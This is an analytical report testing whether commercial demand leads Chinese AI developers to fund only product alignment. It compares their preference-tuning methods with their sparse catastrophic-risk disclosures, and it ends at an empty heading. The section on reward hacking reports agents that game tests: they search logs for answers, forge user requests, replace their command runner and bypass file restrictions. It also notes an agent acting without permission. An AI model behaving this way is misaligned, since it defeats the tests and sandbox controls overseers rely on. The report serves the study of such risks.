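# Chinese frontier AI developers and the claim that commercial demand produces only product alignment

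## The claim and the companies compared

Since 2023, a group of Chinese companies has built large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad. All four put much work into training models that please users and stay within Chinese limits on speech. Until the middle of 2026, they published little about the risk of AI causing mass harm. Some people who study AI policy see this record as a natural experiment on what markets will pay for.

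The claim under test is that AI companies that answer only to their customers fund alignment work that improves the product and neglect research on catastrophic risk. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as people intend. The economic reasoning is that customers who get a rude or wrong answer notice, complain and can switch to a rival, but customers don't cancel subscriptions because a developer skipped a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would never have been customers, so their losses would not reduce the developer's sales.

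The claim has a weak form, that commercial demand is enough to produce well-behaved products, and a strong form, that demand produces nothing else. People who argue about the claim often switch between the two. The weak form could be true and the strong form false if, for example, banks refused to buy any model that a thief could turn against the banks' systems.

The strong form is also a causal claim, which makes it harder to test than it looks. If a company tests its models for weapons knowledge because a law requires it or because its founder worries about the subject, that doesn't refute the strong form, since customer demand didn't cause the testing. A company that runs no such tests doesn't prove the strong form either, because the reason may be something other than its customers' indifference. Even the weak form is hard to check in China, because a filter that removes forbidden political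 answers satisfies the authorities whether or not users want it.

### What counts as which kind of work

Product alignment means the training and filtering that make a model helpful, polite, reliable and acceptable to its users and to the authorities where it is sold. One example is preference tuning, in which a developer trains a model, after its initial training, to give answers that people (or a model of their judgments) rate higher. Another is content compliance, which means keeping outputs within legal limits on what may be said.

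Catastrophic-risk research is work on preventing mass harm from AI, including weapons misuse, large cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as building a biological weapon, and experiments on whether a model will resist its operators' attempts to shut it down. This definition is not purely Western, since DeepSeek's own risk policy of December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the summary in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

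Some alignment work is relevant to both product quality and loss of control. For example, a coding model told to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or quietly edit the tests. Customers pay for fixed programs, so training the model not to cheat gives the developer a better product to sell. Researchers who worry about loss of control study the same behavior, because a system that games small checks may also game the checks people use to supervise it.

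Whether the strong form of the claim holds depends on how one counts such work. If it counts as catastrophic-risk research, the strong form is false, since customers pay for some of it. If it counts only as product alignment, the strong form can still hold but claims less. Work that no paying user would miss is more telling evidence, and a distinction in DeepSeek's policy helps identify it. According to the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. An inclination to deceive spoils the product for everybody, but a dangerous ability that stays dormant in normal use costs the seller nothing, and finding it takes a deliberate search.

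### The four companies

A company that releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. An API lets other firms' software send requests to a model, and those firms pay by the amount of text processed.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, the fund's profits paid for the research until June 2026, when Liang first took outside money in a round of more than 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion of his own. A second round in the autumn reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $16 billion. DeepSeek had not confirmed that sum when 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, checked the company registry and found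 Liang still in control. DeepSeek sells API access very cheaply, and 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) doubted that sales volume covered the cost of computing. The company publishes its models' weights. Its leading model in October 2026 was an upgraded V4.1-Flash, which The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* placed close to the best models anywhere.

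Qwen is a team inside Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and has no outside shareholders of its own. It released its first models in 2023. Alibaba funds the team and earns the money back indirectly, by renting out computing power and building Qwen into its shopping services. It has opened the weights of most Qwen models but sells some of the largest, such as 2025's Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that developers around the world build on the open models. The current generation is Qwen4. TechNode reported on 4 December 2026 that Alibaba had opened a compact version, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

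Zhipu is the oldest of the independent firms. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Before the listing, it earned most of its revenue by installing models on the servers of businesses and public bodies, and a smaller share from API sales. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put Zhipu's market value at $66 billion in September. In February 2026, Zhipu released the first model in its flagship GLM-5 line, which has 744 billion parameters and runs on Huawei chips. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes that model as open-weight and just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding tests.

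Moonshot is the closest match to the kind of company the claim describes. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG. It increasingly depends on sales. Its annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in June 2026, and 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* attributed more than 70% of revenue to the API and reported growth in paying users abroad. In September the company filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. In October 2026 it announced its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Kimi technical blog and promised to release the full weights by 4 November.

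ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax are also large developers, but they come up less often in this comparison. ByteDance runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent invests in DeepSeek and Moonshot and also competes with them. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has since opened some of its flagships. MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026.

### Why China looks like a test

Isolating the effect of customers requires companies that are technically strong, sell in a difficult market, and have no separate reason to care about catastrophe. The American evidence is unclear on the last point because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for starting their companies. When Anthropic tests a model for weapons knowledge, an outsider cannot easily tell whether customer demand or the founders' concerns led to the test.

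China seems to avoid that difficulty. CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems by June 2026, most of them competing on price. None of the leading ones was founded chiefly to reduce the risks of AI. If customer demand alone could produce research on severe dangers, it might be expected to appear at these companies. They did little such research in the years before mid-2026, as one would expect if demand alone cannot produce it.

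But "answers only to customers" describes some of these firms badly. 虎嗅网 quotes a speaker from DeepSeek who recalls that the first few dozen staff never thought about how much money they would make or about going public. The outside investors in DeepSeek's first round, apart from a state AI fund, got no vote and accepted a five-year lock-in. A company funded on those terms can ignore its customers for quite a while. Qwen answers to a parent group. The state is also becoming an owner. It supplied 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round and 27% in the second, according to figures from The Information relayed in 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

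### Why it may be a poor test

Suppose a farmer tries a new fertiliser only on the south field, which also gets more sun, and it yields more wheat than the other field. The farmer cannot tell whether the fertiliser or the sun caused the higher yield, and more measurements of the same two fields will not help. The sun is a confound, a second difference between the compared cases that could explain the result as well as the supposed cause could. To separate the two, the farmer needs a sunny field without fertiliser or a shaded one with it.

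Chinese and American developers differ in at least three ways besides the absence of a founding safety mission.

The companies work under different governments. Chinese rules on what a model may say make content compliance a condition of doing business, so a company has to spend money on it before hearing from any customer. Beijing also promotes the industry. Stanford HAI judged that state support had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open-weight models without being the only cause. CNAS goes much further and treats the party-state as the force that "builds, shapes, and deploys" these systems. CNAS is making a case about threats to American security, and its description fits DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund rather poorly, but state influence confounds the comparison even if only Stanford HAI's milder judgment is right. The legal setting is also changing. In October 2026,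 *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described a Chinese proposal to require government approval before frontier models go abroad, with automatic approval for open-source releases. In the same weeks, a US order barred DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement.

The supply of specialists in catastrophic risk also differs, and a company cannot hire them where few exist, whatever its customers want. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, called the Chinese safety field far less mature than the American one in both technical work and policy. China's new safety association, a coalition of existing institutes, had no dedicated staff or budget of its own at the time. The commentary also reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, so they were aware of the subject.

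The models also differ in what they can do. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon beyond what a search engine offers, its developer has less to find by testing for that risk, and if stronger models are already on sale elsewhere, withholding this one protects few people. The gap with the strongest models has changed quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). A company's silence about catastrophic risk is therefore different evidence in August 2026 than it was in 2024, so any statement about what a company did needs a date.

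### What each explanation predicts

That leaves four possible explanations: customer demand, regulation, founding ideas together with the surrounding research community, and distance from the capability frontier. They are hard to separate by looking at China alone, because they occur together there. Two other comparisons can help. Western companies without a safety mission face the same commercial pressure but different laws, and they draw on a different pool of researchers. A single company followed over time keeps its founder and most of its customers, while regulations and its models' capabilities change.

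| Explanation | Early pattern in China, to mid-2026 | Western companies without a safety mission | Timing of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Much product alignment, little catastrophic-risk research | The same pattern, wherever sales dominate | When large buyers begin to ask for safeguards |
| Regulation | Effort goes where rules are strict, so mainly to content compliance | Less content compliance; catastrophic-risk work where a law requires it | Soon after new rules, or after credible notice of them |
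| Founders and research communities | Little catastrophic-risk research, because few insiders press for it | Less than at mission-led rivals, but more than in China, since they hire from the same pool | Gradual and uneven, following new staff and institutes |
| Distance from the frontier | Little, because the models add little to existing dangers | Much at companies near the frontier, little at those behind | As each company's models approach the frontier |

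The first column barely helps in choosing between the four explanations, because they all predict that Chinese developers would do little catastrophic-risk research in the early years. People cite this lack of research most often as support for the claim about customers, but it supports the other three explanations about equally well. The other two columns do distinguish between the explanations, at least in theory.

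The last column is messier in practice because the suspected causes have tended to occur together. Within about six months of 2026, DeepSeek took its first outside investment, gained large state shareholders, hired a finance chief amid reports of a planned stock-market listing, and released a model close to the frontier.

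## How Chinese developers tune models to please users

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both patterns occur in the web pages it learned from. Developers turn it into an assistant with further rounds of training, called post-training. Most of what Chinese companies have published about alignment concerns post-training and appears in the technical reports that accompany new models.

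DeepSeek has given an unusually detailed account of how it trained R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes each stage of training, and its supplement gives the sizes of the datasets. DeepSeek has since replaced parts of this training method, so the paper is evidence of the company's priorities around the start of 2025, not its current practice.

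### Preference tuning step by step

Supervised fine-tuning improves a raw model by training it to imitate good answers, which somebody has to write. Preference tuning uses people's choices between answers instead. Choosing is easier than writing, because few people can produce a good sonnet on request but most can say which of two they like better.

The developer first collects comparisons by generating two answers to a request and asking a judge to pick the better one. The judge can be a person, but for R1 DeepSeek used its previous model, V3. DeepSeek told V3 to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision. V3 judged every pair four times, with the answers in random order, since a model may favour an answer because of its position. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and dropped the pairs that came out nearly level. It also kept preferred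 and rejected answers at similar lengths, so that training on them would not simply reward length. That left 66,000 pairs. Some of the requests came from users who had agreed to share them, but V3 made the judgments about what users like.

The developer then fits a reward model, a language model modified to put out a single number for each answer. The usual link between such numbers and the judge's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to request $x$, the probability that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is

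$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Because predictions depend only on the gap between scores, adding ten to every score would change none of them. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank answers but has no built-in level at which an answer becomes acceptable.

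In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. The developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a saved earlier copy of the model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, training can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates because it never saw anything like them.

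### Scoring each answer against its group

To learn from a score, the training algorithm needs to know whether the answer did better than expected. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains another network to predict the expected reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average serves as the expectation. An answer with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers gets the advantage

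$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four had been right, each right answer's advantage would have been only 0.58, so a right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, limited the size of each update, and kept the penalty for drifting from the saved copy.

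The algorithm calculates advantages the same way wherever the rewards come from. If a reward model scores four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the answer that scored 4 was flattering, the model learns to flatter. An outsider can therefore learn little about a company's priorities from its algorithm, and more from its choice of rewards.

### What R1's training rewarded

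DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, without any preference data. It used fixed rules to reward maths answers that matched the reference answer and programs that passed tests, with a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer.

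To make a product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added the four steps that follow R1-Zero in the table. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model, here a version of GPT-4, judges which of two answers is better. Both scores are percentages, measured after each step.

| Step | What DeepSeek rewarded or had the model imitate | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Correct answers; required format | 77.9 | 24.7 |
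| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | Readable, conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Correct answers; format; keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Correct reasoning; good writing and factual answers | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | Correct answers; helpfulness; harmlessness; format; one language | 79.8 | 87.6 |

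In the supplement, DeepSeek calls its motivation for the conversational examples "primarily product-driven." It says users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud, so annotators and V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in the first person. In the same passage, DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The reward for keeping to one language is better evidence of priorities, because DeepSeek accepted a small loss in performance to use it. In a trial on a smaller model, the reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered the score on a coding test, while maths results held steady. DeepSeek's stated reason for using it was that people prefer text they can read.

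DeepSeek added helpfulness and harmlessness to the rewards only in the last step. The helpfulness reward model assessed only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. For harmlessness, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled each response safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines, and trained a second reward model to distinguish them. This model scored responses individually instead of in pairs, and assessed the reasoning as well as the answer. The reinforcement learning then used 66,000 general requests for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness.

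These figures do not show whether helpfulness or safety mattered more to the company. Its reinforcement learning used more than five times as many prompts for helpfulness as for safety. But it trained the safety reward model on 106,000 labelled responses and the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, which could be used to argue that safety mattered more.

Preference tuning was also a smaller part of R1's training than DeepSeek's reputation for pleasing users might suggest. About three quarters of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples were maths and code. In the final reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, explains this order by saying that new reasoning skills are fragile, and that simple rules can build them up safely before vaguer rewards are added.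 During that final stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points and its AIME score by less than two. However, its programming contest rating also rose, and the stage mixed several rewards, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the preference rewards.

In this report's terms, nearly all of this is product alignment, including the harmlessness training. Labeling text as safe or unsafe can help teach a model to refuse a request for an explosives recipe, which matters, but the labels cannot show how much the model knows about explosives or what happens when somebody retrains the open weights to stop refusing. Guo and colleagues acknowledged the retraining problem. They also ran a separate safety evaluation of the finished model, which belongs with the record on severe risks. The training figures also don't separate harms that bother users from answers that would fail China's legal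 content tests.

### Qwen, Zhipu and Moonshot

The other three companies published comparable reports in 2025, which are also out of date now. The companies' methods differ more than their aims.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 in an order similar to R1's, according to its May 2025 technical report. It started with worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on just under 4,000 problems with checkable answers. Next, it taught the model to answer either quickly or after long reasoning. The final stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Alibaba based rewards on rules where possible, and used another model to compare the response with a reference answer where one existed. For open-ended requests, it trained a reward model on human preferences, with the stated aims of helpfulness, engagement and style.

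Zhipu's August 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes training separate expert models for reasoning, agent work and general chat, then combining them by training a single model on their outputs. When comparing answers, Zhipu's human annotators considered safety together with factual accuracy and obedience to instructions. Zhipu also used a round of reinforcement learning to address faults such as stray words in another language, endless repetition and broken formatting. These appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the team searched for prompts likely to trigger them. A business that sends a model a million requests a day would encounter such faults constantly, even though they would hardly affect benchmark scores.

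Moonshot went furthest in replacing human judges. In the method it published for Kimi K2 in July 2025, the model acts as both actor and critic, writing several answers to a request and then comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity. Others block two known tricks for impressing a judge by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the question or to explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

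A model that grades its own work risks reinforcing its own mistakes. To counter this, Moonshot kept retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that accuracy learned there would carry over to matters of taste. It acknowledged that the rubrics could favour confident answers where some doubt would be more honest. K2's training also covered safety. People wrote starting prompts about violence, fraud and discrimination, one model reworked them into more sophisticated attacks, and another marked K2's responses as pass or fail.

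By 2026 DeepSeek had changed how it combines these ingredients. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models for separate domains, each still trained with fine-tuning and then GRPO, using rewards suited to its domain. On-policy distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that used to follow. A student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model would have given, which provides guidance on every word instead of one score at the end. By imitating the specialists, the final model can still pick up whatever their rewards favoured.

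V4 also has three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained each with its own length penalty. This serves customers, who pay by the amount of text and do not want long reasoning in response to a simple message.

### When the model games the score

Each of these methods trains a model against a proxy for what people want, and the model can learn to score well on the proxy without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek encountered this when it trained R1 against the helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek added preference rewards only late in training. For reasoning tasks, it chose fixed rules over learned reward models because the rules seemed much harder to exploit.

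However, R1 could not use tools, which protected the rules. An agent, a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps, can tamper with the checker itself. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that coding agents write the expected outputs into their programs, copy reference solutions or exploit gaps in the test environment. It attributes much of this to sparse feedback and fragile tests.

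*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, on the same tasks in the same environment. V3, whose post-training relied mostly on imitation, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, whose post-training used only reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two share a base model but differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. R1-Zero was also an experiment, not the model DeepSeek sold to customers. Two American models showed a similar pattern, with rates of 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8% for its reasoning model o1.

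*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper about infrastructure, describes what DeepSeek's agents do in training. It presents the system that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which agents practise. One unit of the system serves about three million sandboxes a day. Concordia AI (2026), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, listed the disclosure among the topics of its Brief #30 in October.

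Agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests that seemed to come from the user. Some tried to replace the program that executes their commands. Others looked elsewhere for ready-made solutions, for instance by installing a newer release of a software package that already contained the function they had to write. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to bypass the restriction with a low-level disk operation, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

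DeepSeek tries to prevent cheating mostly by controlling the agent's environment. It removes leftover answers from the environment before an agent enters. Access rules block agents from the logs and internal channels even when they have full administrator rights inside the sandbox, and each task can reach only the network addresses on its list. Huang and colleagues say these controls solve only part of the problem. They don't report how much cheating the controls prevented, because the paper's experiments cover speed, memory and processor use.

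The developers give practical reasons for this work. Cheating spoils the training signal and makes test scores meaningless, and damaged machines interrupt other work. Still, the work matters for preventing loss of control as well as for sales, and Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on AI accidents whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

How far this counts against the strong form of the claim depends on whether the agent would still take the answers if it could reach them. The controls block access either way, so they can't show this. To find out, researchers have to leave the answers accessible and watch what the agent does, and a customer has less obvious reason to pay for that experiment than for the controls.

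### What the reports leave out

None of these accounts states how much a company spent on alignment. The closest figure is DeepSeek's estimate that producing R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 took 147,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This total excludes salaries and the cost of building V3, and it does not separate spending on helpfulness, harmlessness and mathematics. Long author lists do not help measure alignment work either, because they do not include the hours each person spent on each task.

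DeepSeek's disclosure has gaps even on its data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's centre for research on large AI models (CRFM) in December 2025, records no information on how DeepSeek acquired its data and gives the company zero on the question about its main public datasets.

Unpublished work is the hardest gap in the evidence to account for. Companies write technical reports partly to advertise their models, so they have more reason to describe a method that raised a model's scores than a test that found something alarming. A team may have run dangerous-capability evaluations without publishing the results. A long chapter on preference tuning is also poor evidence of heavy investment, because a method that needs few resources can take many pages to explain.

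## What Chinese developers published on catastrophic risk

The shortage of published work on catastrophic risk is harder to document than preference tuning. As of September 2026, the evidence is mainly one long safety evaluation from DeepSeek, a count of releases, grades from an outside panel and two public pledges.

### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 in the supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model, about eight months after releasing the weights. It ran R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. It also tested the model in 50 languages and tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse.

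DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without the company's filter, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much higher with the filter on. The filter checks conversations against a keyword list and passes suspicious ones to another model for review. It runs on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights don't get it. Jailbreaks made every model in the comparison give more unsafe answers, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this is a bigger problem for open models, whose users may run them without a filter. It advised other developers to add similar controls.

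Like the safety labels in R1's training, these tests concern a model's willingness to help, not its knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent passes even if it knows the chemistry, and one that gives incorrect instructions fails.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help an attacker. The developer usually starts with a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, gives it tools and plenty of time, and asks specialists how far its answers would take an attacker. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists do this for Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. DeepSeek warned in its paper's ethics statement that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's dangerous plans more workable, but the paper includes no equivalent evaluation.

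DeepSeek also expanded the paper's discussion of safety after comments from the journal's reviewers, so at least some of the disclosure was due more to scientific publishing than to customers.

### Counting releases

The broadest measurement comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety material but no result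 specific to the model.

SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the firm counted a result only if it was public, concrete and tied to a particular version of a model. The result could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This is much broader than catastrophic risk, since a test of whether a model leaks phone numbers would qualify. Only three of the launch documents, or about one release in 286, covered the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of that kind.

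SecurityLab also reports that results for 16 releases came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Late results are somewhat useful for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can still add a filter or withdraw the service. They are much less useful for open weights. If a test shows six weeks after launch that a model gives real help with pathogens, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

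The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of how much testing took place, partly because it counts every release equally. A company that publishes one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest scores 12.5%, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. Companies that release open weights tend to publish many small variants, so this probably lowers the Chinese figure a good deal. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published dangerous-capability results and models could do little that would have justified testing them.

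A generous correction for releases that weren't new models raises the rates, but they remain low, especially for cyber and biological capability. If only 100 of the 857 releases were really new models, and every published result belonged to a different one of them, then 31% of the new models would have had some safety result, 9% would have had one by launch, and 3% would have had a launch document covering cyber or biological capability. Model age doesn't fully explain the low rates either, because SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, which are mostly recent.

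The sample includes no Western companies. The same count for everything OpenAI, Google and Meta had released since 2021, including small variants, would surely also produce a figure far below 100%. Without that comparison, we can't tell how unusual 3.6% is. SemiAnalysis's work is good evidence that Chinese developers rarely published safety results by launch, but only weak evidence that they did so less often than other developers.

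### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine Chinese and Western companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers then gave the companies letter grades. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

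Each reviewer graded only their assigned domains and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which came first overall.

| Domain | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
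| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Z.ai and Alibaba fit the claimed pattern quite well, because they trailed OpenAI and Google DeepMind by much more on the kind of work that customers supposedly ignore. On current harms, a domain that relies heavily on benchmarks of model behavior, the two Chinese companies each got a C-, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. On risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, the Chinese companies failed, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+.

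But the narrow gap on current harms makes the Chinese companies look somewhat better than they should. That domain also covers serious incidents and military use, and reviewers cited lawsuits over suicides when they discussed OpenAI and Google. A company with fewer users abroad has fewer chances to face such a suit. Meta, xAI and France's Mistral also received an F for existential safety, which means preparation for systems that people might lose control of, so that grade is not unique to the Chinese companies.

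DeepSeek fits the pattern less well because it also did badly on current harms, and reviewers noted its weak results on the safety benchmarks. If commercial demand reliably produced models that behave well on such tests, DeepSeek should have scored better. Perhaps its customers care more about price and coding ability than about refusals, or perhaps it had little need to meet their demands because a hedge fund funded it until June 2026.

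### What the companies disclosed about their flagships

For its risk-assessment grades, the Future of Life Institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation. It found no mention of tests in any of these areas for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. For Zhipu's GLM-5, it found one relevant result, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software.

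The institute did not count that score as risk assessment, although Anthropic used the same benchmark in its cyber risk assessment of Opus 4.7. Zhipu reported the score as a sign of what its model can do, which is a selling point to customers who write software. The company measured an ability that attackers could use, but it set no threshold and did not say what it would do if the score rose. Demand for capable models evidently can lead developers to measure some dangerous skills. It is much less obvious that a developer would measure how well its model helps people work with pathogens to impress ordinary buyers.

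Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey. It said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, which is stronger evidence than silence would have been. Reviewers credited Zhipu with procedures for handling incidents, measures against threats from models in internal use, and some safety research built into its products.

Alibaba did not answer the survey, but the panel found more in its public record than the letter grades suggest. The Qwen team works on model-level safety, and Alibaba's security department adds a second layer. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also judged that the company had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. Alibaba was fairly open about these problems, which concern both product quality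 and loss of control, but it published nothing on weapons.

Several of the practices missing at the Chinese companies were also missing at the other companies assessed. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its assessed flagship. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The institute also found no company that had commissioned independent experts to check its internal safety evaluations.

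The Index does not include Moonshot. The institute picked companies partly from a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition despite a drop in the rankings. SemiAnalysis included Moonshot in its count but pooled it with eight other firms. Moonshot, the Chinese company that best matches the claim, therefore has the thinnest record in both studies.

The companies were silent, but Chinese researchers as a whole were publishing on AI safety. Their output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which cites a Concordia AI database.

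### Two pledges and what followed

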